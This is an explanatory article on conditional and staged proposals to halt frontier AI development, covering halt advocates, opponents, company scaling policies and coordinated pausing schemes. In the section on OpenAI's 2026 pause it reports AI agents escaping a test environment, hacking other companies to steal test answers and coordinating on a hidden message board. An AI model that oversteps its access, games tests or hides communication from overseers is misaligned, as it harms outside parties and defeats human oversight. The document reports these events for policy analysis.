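# Conditional and staged compromises between those who want AI development halted and those who oppose a halt

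## The two sides and the terms of a conditional halt

Some people want to stop the development of successors to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They expect this work to lead to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, and they doubt that anyone could control it. Others think a halt would do harm, could not work, or would come too early. Proposals for a conditional halt fall between these positions. They would stop development only if an agreed event occurs, build the means of stopping before deciding whether to use them, or slow development in stages.

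The dispute reached national politics in 2026. In June Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way of pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the incident in September when he announced a bill against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

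### Those who want a halt

Halt advocates disagree about how long a stop should last, how much existing AI should survive it, and whether anything could justify starting again.

The best-known demand for an indefinite stop came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning the AI industry about superintelligence for some twenty years. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for Time magazine, responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause. He thought six months "better than no moratorium" but did not sign because the letter asked for too little. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, with no exemptions for governments or militaries.

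Yudkowsky proposed that states shut down the large clusters of AI chips and track every such chip sold. They would cap the computing power (compute) that anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, they should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and nuclear-armed states should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He considered one exception, for AI that works solely on biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

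In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, they call for an international treaty to ban the development of superintelligence. They write that a ban in one country would not help, since work would go on elsewhere until somebody succeeded.

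The case for stopping now rather than at the last safe moment is that nobody knows when that moment is. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that because the critical thresholds are unknown, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". A MIRI researcher makes the same point in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and adds that a plan to race ahead of China might leave only a couple of months for solving the safety problems. Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and governments can find a data centre of that size by its power lines and its heat, but better algorithms would let a dangerous project run on fewer chips and so be harder to find.

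Yudkowsky has left little room for a bargain. Speaking to the New York Times about what his book might achieve, he dismissed anything less than an effective treaty as a "sad little consolation prize", as The Decoder reported in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. The draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is more flexible. According to one of its notes, worried states might prefer smaller first steps that do not yet shut down AI research.

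The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed pausing AI training until developers know how to build more powerful systems safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. The pause would cover any general model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or is likely to exceed the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would approve or refuse new training runs. Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in images, would be exempt. PauseAI concedes that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case it would never allow training to resume.

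The group's German branch now sets a higher threshold for which systems to pause. About 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026 to demand an agreement to pause "the most powerful AI systems", without naming a model. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) says that the group does not want to abolish today's AI.

The Sanders bill, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas co-sponsors, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so ending it depends on setting up an institution rather than solving a scientific problem. The threshold for the ban is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applies the term to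 AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released Astra, a model that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said might count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Depending on how a regulator read the definition, the ban could reach products already on sale.

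Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants governments to go further than a halt and destroy every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. Its members argue that nobody should ever build an AGI, because no experiment can show that one will stay safe forever. They would first set a legal limit of 10^25 operations, about what they believe GPT-4 took to train, and then cut it to 10^12, ten trillion times lower, even if some infrastructure collapsed as a result. A new federal agency would enforce these rules, and only people who believe that controlling such AI is impossible could join it.

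Other protesters in the autumn of 2026 asked for a freeze. In September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts had called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. On 20 October, a national walkout in the United States used the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Demonstrators wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better regulation from Congress, as KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported. The organisers argued in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* that the people should determine the future of AI, not the heads of technology companies. Their partners included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, which do not work mainly on AI.

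The marches of 14 November had a narrower aim. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Agence France-Presse. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and the marchers wanted them to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence, which they defined as AI beyond human cognitive abilities. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, who founded the group Stop the AI Race, told the crowd he feared that American and Chinese companies would soon build AI intelligent enough to kill everyone present. Organisers announced marches for the same day in New York, Washington and Paris. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the Paris march ran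 from the American embassy past the Chinese one to the Trocadéro, and marchers there demanded a deal between Trump and Xi to stop the AI arms race.

A freeze and a ban on superintelligence are different requests, even when the same people campaign for both. (Stop the AI Race was also a partner in the October walkout.) A freeze would hold AI at its current level, while a ban on superintelligence would let companies keep improving their models up to a limit that somebody would have to define. The ban also has wider support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists supporters from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the broadcaster Steve Bannon.

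### Those who oppose one

Halt opponents have no common programme, and someone who holds one of their objections may reject the next.

American AI companies and policymakers fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would hand the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are closing the gap, as Axios reported in the summer of 2026. Companies have the same fear of one another, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Many halt advocates agree that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a rival, and the San Francisco marchers want a treaty for that reason. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said at the march that OpenAI would take the lead if only Anthropic slowed down, and that China would if only the United States did.

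A treaty would not satisfy people who object to losing AI's benefits, because a halt that everyone observed would lose the most. One opponent argued in a 2023 LessWrong forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that stopping AI would forfeit medicine that might greatly lengthen human life, and could lead to technological stagnation. The commenter thought this view was fairly mainstream among effective accelerationists, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is tied to those shares.

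Others think nobody has shown the danger to be real, or large enough to justify a halt. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion said nearly everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and nearly everyone would join him if it were 50% or more. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where extracts from the same article were posted, a commenter who said they were really afraid of AGI, but put the chance of doom below 20%, called the plan insane because it risked nuclear war. A different kind of sceptic was prominent by September 2026. Axios noted that these critics regard talk of doom as another form of hype for the AI industry and would rather discuss what AI does to people now.

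Some critics agree that AI is dangerous but reject a halt because they think states cannot coordinate on this scale. One reply to the 2025 book argues that no treaty could enforce the ban it proposes, and that only something like a world government could, which nobody knows how to create. Critics who argue this way do not always have an alternative.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects to the power that enforcing a ban would create. He asks how anyone can prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If nobody can, then a ban that lasts until superintelligence is proven safe needs an officially approved place to build it. As the Marketing AI Institute relates his argument, a consortium of governments would presumably run that place, and governments already have armies and police. The ban would therefore give the most powerful technology to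 the institutions best able to abuse it.

Halt advocates have tried to answer a milder version of Ball's question, which is that a complete stop would also stop safety work, because researchers learn how to make AI safe by working on AI. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* lists this objection next to the AI researcher Nora Belrose's warning about progress that piles up during a pause. PauseAI replies that its proposed agency could approve certain training runs, which already moves the group some way from a total halt towards a conditional one.

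### Pause, pacing, red line, trigger, off switch

A *halt* is any stop to frontier development, whatever its length. A *pause* is a halt that its supporters expect to end, either on a set date or once a *release condition* is met. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, called for a pause of six months, while PauseAI sets two release conditions. *Moratorium* can mean either a halt or a pause. Yudkowsky, who declined to sign the letter, used the word for an indefinite stop.

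*Pacing* means deliberately limiting the speed of progress without stopping it, so someone can favour pacing and oppose a halt. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and proposes delaying it until 2040. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to prepare for each new level of capability.

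The remaining terms concern *if-then commitments*, the AI policy name for promises of the form "if this happens, we will do that". For example, many outdoor swimming pools require everyone to leave the water if the lifeguard hears thunder, and to stay out until thirty minutes after the last clap. A nervous swimmer and a relaxed one can both agree to this rule in advance, because neither has to get out unless there is thunder.

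The thunder is the *trigger*, the observable condition that sets off the promised action. A *red line* is what must never happen, here a swimmer being in the water when lightning strikes. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a useful trigger comes before the red line it protects. If the red line were a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, the trigger might be a test score showing that a model is getting close to that ability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, gives a reason for acting early: many experts expect human control over AI to become increasingly difficult in the coming years.

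An *off switch* is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development. Governments would build it before deciding whether to use it, and could start by tracking AI chips across borders. According to the proposal on the book's website, this would give even states that do not yet believe in the danger the option to intervene later.

### Six questions for any conditional halt

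Two proposals may both be called "conditional pauses" but have little else in common. Comparing them on six questions shows how much they differ.

1. **What sets it off?** For Yudkowsky and PauseAI nothing further needs to happen, because they consider the present danger sufficient. A conditional halt has to name an event, and name it clearly enough that people who disagree about the danger will agree on whether it has occurred.
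2. **Who judges?** PauseAI would create an international agency, and Sanders and Casar a federal one. A company could also judge itself. Stop AI's rule about beliefs would settle most cases in advance.
3. **What must then stop?** It could be the training of new models, their release, the production of chips or the publication of research. PauseAI's pause covers large general models only, while the proposal on the book's website extends to AI experiments and published papers.
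4. **Whom does it bind?** The answer ranges from one company to every member of the United Nations, which is PauseAI's aim. The Sanders bill would bind developers under American law and direct the government to work with other countries on the rest.
5. **What ends it?** A date, a proof of safety, a working regulator or, for Stop AI, nothing.
6. **When does it begin?** A promise can take effect today and wait years for its trigger, or it can take effect only once others have joined. The July 2026 march of Stop the AI Race asked for the latter kind. Its demand, as Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, recorded it, was that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if every other major company credibly does the same.

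## Companies' promises to stop at a danger threshold

Several AI companies have promised to stop developing a model if it becomes dangerous before they can keep it safe. Anthropic made the first such promise in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar rules within a few months. Eleven other companies had done so by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. These promises are if-then commitments, so a company that makes one can go on training models until the condition is met.

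### How the promises work

Anthropic's original policy had four steps. The company listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. It tested new models for those capabilities. For each level of danger it set out the safeguards it would need, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. (Scaling means making models more capable, mostly by training them with more compute.)

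The early levels were specific. ASL-3 covered models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters to block such help and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first testing rules allowed at most three months' worth of smaller improvements between full assessments and required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the dangerous level. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about what such models could do.

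OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Since a 2025 revision, the framework has had two levels, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

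Meta promised in 2025 to stop development if a frontier model reached a critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

All three promises apply only when a model is dangerous and the safeguards are missing. A company that builds its safeguards in time never has to stop, however capable its models become. Supporters see this as a strength because it gives the company a reason to build safeguards. Someone who believes that no foreseeable safeguard could control superintelligence will see it as permission to continue.

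### The argument over conditional promises in 2023

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, helped develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. He estimated that if developers built advanced AI soon and on roughly the present course, the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) was between 10% and 90%.

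Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. Regulation would back a global pause on making general AI more capable, building more chips for large training runs, and researching more efficient training. The pause would end once it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before the next dangerous step. He thought these pauses and small advances might continue for decades.

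He did not campaign for such a pause, partly because he feared that campaigning would lead to a worse one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A government might ban large training runs but let chips and algorithms improve, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought an American law that held training runs at their current size until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks would probably be good. But he thought a pause by executive order, with patchy enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it, would be bad.

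A conditional promise appealed to Karnofsky because people who rejected his estimate of the danger could still support it. Some thought the risks far-fetched. Others thought them real but manageable, and believed safety research needed more capable models to work on. A third group cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky hoped they would all agree that a pause would be right under certain conditions, without having to agree that these were the only ones. They could revise the list later. He also wanted governments to impose stricter rules than companies would choose for themselves.

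Halt advocates thought this approach would make a real pause less likely. In the essay "Lying is cowardice, not strategy", Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that many people in the AI safety community believed work towards human-level AI should already have stopped, but publicly promoted something milder and so misled everyone else about what the situation required. METR, then called ARC Evals, had described responsible scaling as a pragmatic middle ground. Critics objected that this description made a pause look extreme without any argument against it, and that a politician who wanted a reasonable compromise would then settle on continued scaling, which the companies could call responsible.

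Karnofsky's public support for a global pause was one answer to the charge of concealment. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and founded the organisation that METR grew out of, took a similar position. He agreed that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that included chip production would reduce the risk more than even very good scaling policies. But he expected it to be costly and politically difficult, and did not want it to be the only option. He thought scaling policies could bring most of the benefit, win wider support and make effective regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations about them if he had believed they made regulation harder.

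Karnofsky accepted that governments might treat the companies' promises as sufficient, but he thought the risk was worth taking. He argued that lawmakers would treat the promises as a minimum if there was strong political support for regulation, and that without such support, an industry standard that included a conditional pause would be better than nothing. He also disliked the idea of opposing an improvement only because people might mistake it for a solution.

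One participant in the online debate gave rough estimates of the chance of doom, which the writer admitted were not well considered. The estimates were 35% by default, 25% if the American president ordered a pause in scaling in 2024, 5% if a regulator enforced good scaling policies by law, and 3% with a full international halt of ten years or more. These figures support Christiano's view that conditional rules can bring most of the benefit of a halt, but they do so only for rules that a government enforces. A critic in the same discussion asked what would make a company stop voluntarily. Without objective tests accepted by every company, the critic wrote, a company could always argue that pausing alone would not help; Anthropic made that argument in 2026.

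### How Anthropic reworded its promise

Both leading companies kept the right to change their rules. OpenAI (2023) called its framework a "living document", and Anthropic has used the same phrase for its policy.

The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 the company widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this exception, which was in a footnote, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

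The 2024 revision also loosened the tests. Anthropic replaced its fixed evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from the threshold, and allowed six months' worth of smaller improvements between full assessments, up from three. A model that could copy itself and operate without people would now prompt further testing instead of automatically triggering the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it originally considered, did not require them.

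Anthropic reached one of its triggers in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect and, because they were ready, did not need to stop. But that same month it had made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

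Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards this episode as a partial success. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with such weapons. The work needed many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

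In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause. It had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in promising to act alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

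The triggers had also proved much less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that it could not make a strong case to other companies or governments while it was itself unsure of the risk.

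At its higher levels, the policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its future models against state-backed attackers. The research institute RAND had judged the strongest form of such security "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could plausibly reach the required level within about two years only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by limiting its business so severely that the effect would be similar. This gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to stop.

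The argument about competition would have been just as strong in 2023, and Karnofsky does not claim it is new. He says Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly to fix design flaws, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards, to test practices that lawmakers might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He concedes that people could easily have read the old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

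Some of those readers got that impression from Anthropic's employees. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that employees had contrasted the policy with the company's vaguer assurances and said to hold Anthropic to it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered every company's safety commitments worthless. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy. Yudkowsky asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader, who wanted to give him credit, asked where he had said so beforehand.

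Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, which require the company to publish an overall assessment of the danger from its models every three to six months. But they thought Anthropic had given up a useful way to show the world that it takes the danger seriously. In their view, a company that admits to an unacceptable risk in a report and then defends the release will not get the same reaction as one that stops work.

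Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the case that worries halt advocates most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has mentioned the possibility of pausing in other circumstances since April 2026, and the July 2026 version says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in them.

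Anthropic has also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One of the old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic kept only a higher one, a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. In July it clarified that AI tools could make research dramatically faster without crossing this threshold if other factors kept overall progress steady or slowing. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and admits that this has been hard to define. Someone who wanted the company to stop before that process began would now have to wait for a later signal.

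### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype took part in the escape that the company disclosed in July 2026. The two models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to their test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The models also broke into four other services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI staff later said that the company's AI agents had worked together for months before the escape, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

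Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not confirm this, and it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. OpenAI shut down the prototype and stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume.

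On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on customer products. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over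 safety.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Astra went on sale later in September.

OpenAI can argue that it did what it had promised. It held back work that lacked the new safeguards and resumed that work once it considered the safeguards sufficient. The delay was also expensive. The company estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of compute.

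OpenAI never stopped developing Astra altogether, though a plain reading of "halt further development" suggests it should have. By its own account, the two-week pause followed the break-in, which was an accident and not one of the framework's triggers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that as OpenAI's models reached the highest threshold, the company was already rewriting the rules for that threshold. OpenAI said it was "pacing" development, which is a fair description, since it slowed some of its work and continued the rest.

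One of the new rules is a small if-then commitment, and it is clearer than any in the framework. When automated monitors raise a top-priority alarm about a training run or a test, staff have thirty minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether the alarm is real. The rule applies only to that activity, so everything else can continue.

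In August, Senator Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quoted their promises back to them. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints the letter. Sanders cited the break-in, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and the news that researchers had used AI to create new viruses. He said that AI had reached a critical threshold, told the companies to pause development, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. He announced his bill the next month.

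The three promises did not support Sanders's demand equally well. Anthropic's was the 2023 version, which the company had withdrawn six months earlier. Meta's applied only if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, and Sanders gave no evidence that Meta had concluded either. OpenAI's promise supported him best, because the company had said days before that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI had promised to halt only until safeguards were ready, and it would decide when they were. Mowshowitz noted that the company had no interest in an extended pause and that Altman still meant to release Astra soon.

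In September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The model, planned for October, had fallen short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI gave up a product because of a test result rather than an accident, but it did not halt development. A company that withholds a model can keep studying it, use it internally and train its successor, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Withholding a model addresses much of the danger for people who mainly fear misuse by the public, but little of it for those who fear what a model might do inside the company that built it, where the July break-in began.

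### Why neither side trusts a company to judge itself

OpenAI made every important decision about Astra: whether the model had reached the threshold, which work should stop and when the safeguards were sufficient. A halt advocate could object to this without suspecting dishonesty, because the evidence was uncertain and each finding of danger would have cost the company money and delayed its work. Anthropic's new policy has the same weakness. As Williams and Freund observe, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from its published reports, and the policy requires outside review of those reports only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave some of this power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The trust can now ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Other proposals would go further by giving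 outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, access like an employee's inside the companies.

Opponents of a halt object instead that a cautious company may stop when nobody has shown any danger. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision shows how this could happen. The company acted because it could not prove the risk was low, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The filters it introduced were affordable, but a long pause on the same evidence would have cost far more. The tests behind such decisions are also often unreliable. Sceptics who regard talk of doom as advertising would have no reason to believe a company that announced its own model was too dangerous to keep developing.

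A company that stops alone also cannot count on its rivals to follow, since they may be unable to check its evidence or confirm that it has stopped. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a lone pause in such uncertain conditions as crying wolf, though he can imagine a future in which it would be the best way to raise the alarm. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued after the July incident that the situation had become too dangerous for anyone to rationally do capabilities research at a leading company, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. They disagree about how dangerous AI already is, and a company's promise to judge itself cannot settle that question.

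A company that did stop would also have to persuade its own staff to accept the decision. The researchers who train its most capable models would lose their projects, and some might lose their jobs. Many AI companies pay employees partly in shares, whose value would fall if the company stopped improving its products. The researchers could also continue the same work at a competitor, which would speed up that competitor's progress. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. Executives who expect a similar revolt have a strong reason never to find that a model has crossed the danger threshold.

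Companies could make a pause less disruptive by preparing for it. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. People on forums have suggested that companies pay researchers more in cash and less in shares, warn them early, or offer them years of paid leave. Companies could also line up a safety project for each researcher to join if a pause began. This may be easier than it sounds, because software companies often move people between very different teams, but the company would need enough safety work already under way.

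## Shared red lines and pauses triggered by failed tests

A company that stops alone may just hand its lead to a competitor. Some researchers have therefore proposed triggers that would stop several companies at once, and others have asked governments to agree on red lines that no developer in any country may cross. Both plans depend on tests whose results people will accept even when a pause costs them money.

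### How coordinated pausing would work

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, set out a detailed five-step plan for companies in September 2023, the month Anthropic published its first scaling policy. Alaga and Schuett reasoned that if one frontier model has a dangerous capability, similar models elsewhere will probably develop it too, so all the developers should stop together.

1. Developers or outside assessors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or designing biological weapons.
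2. A model fails the test by showing such a capability. Its developer then stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive a warning and stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
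5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold. This could be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so anyone who joined the scheme would have to keep the weights of frontier models private.

The scheme doesn't define when two models are similar. If only models of the same design count, most competitors could continue after a failed test, but if every model of comparable size counts, one failed test could halt all frontier development. Alaga and Schuett leave this definition to later research, along with the question of how to set a danger threshold high enough that pauses are rare but low enough to catch every dangerous model.

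They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can enforce a pause and who can end it.

| Version | Who tests | Who warns the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or an outside body | The developer, by publishing the results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
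| Contract between developers | An auditor | The developer | The other developers, through agreed penalties | The developers jointly |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regard voluntary pausing as a stopgap. A single developer who did not pause might cause severe harm, and developers who run their own tests can arrange to stay below the threshold. A contract would bind developers more firmly, but a company could still keep training and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett eventually want a legal requirement, the only version in which a democratic government takes part in the decision.

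Until then, they find the shared auditor particularly promising. One organisation would run the same tests on everyone's models, so no company would have to rely on a competitor's report. But that organisation would have the power to cost the companies billions of dollars. Some might also try to misuse the scheme. A company that had fallen behind could welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and the leader could dishonestly trigger one to hold back its competitors.

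Competition law is a serious obstacle to any agreement of this kind. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. A joint promise to stop developing a product could break both laws, and American courts may not accept the defence that the agreement served the public.

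Companies could reduce the legal risk by making their promises separately, by reporting a dangerous capability without mentioning any plan to pause, or by communicating only through an auditor. Governments have exempted other industries from competition law for important public purposes and could do the same for AI. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust experts, suggest that developers pay a specialist firm for a formal opinion.

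In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that companies trying to build AGI should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% thought they should pause development if they found "sufficiently dangerous" ones. The sample was small, and respondents could interpret "sufficiently" differently. Someone who already worried about GPT-4 and someone who would wait for a model that could kill millions could both have agreed.

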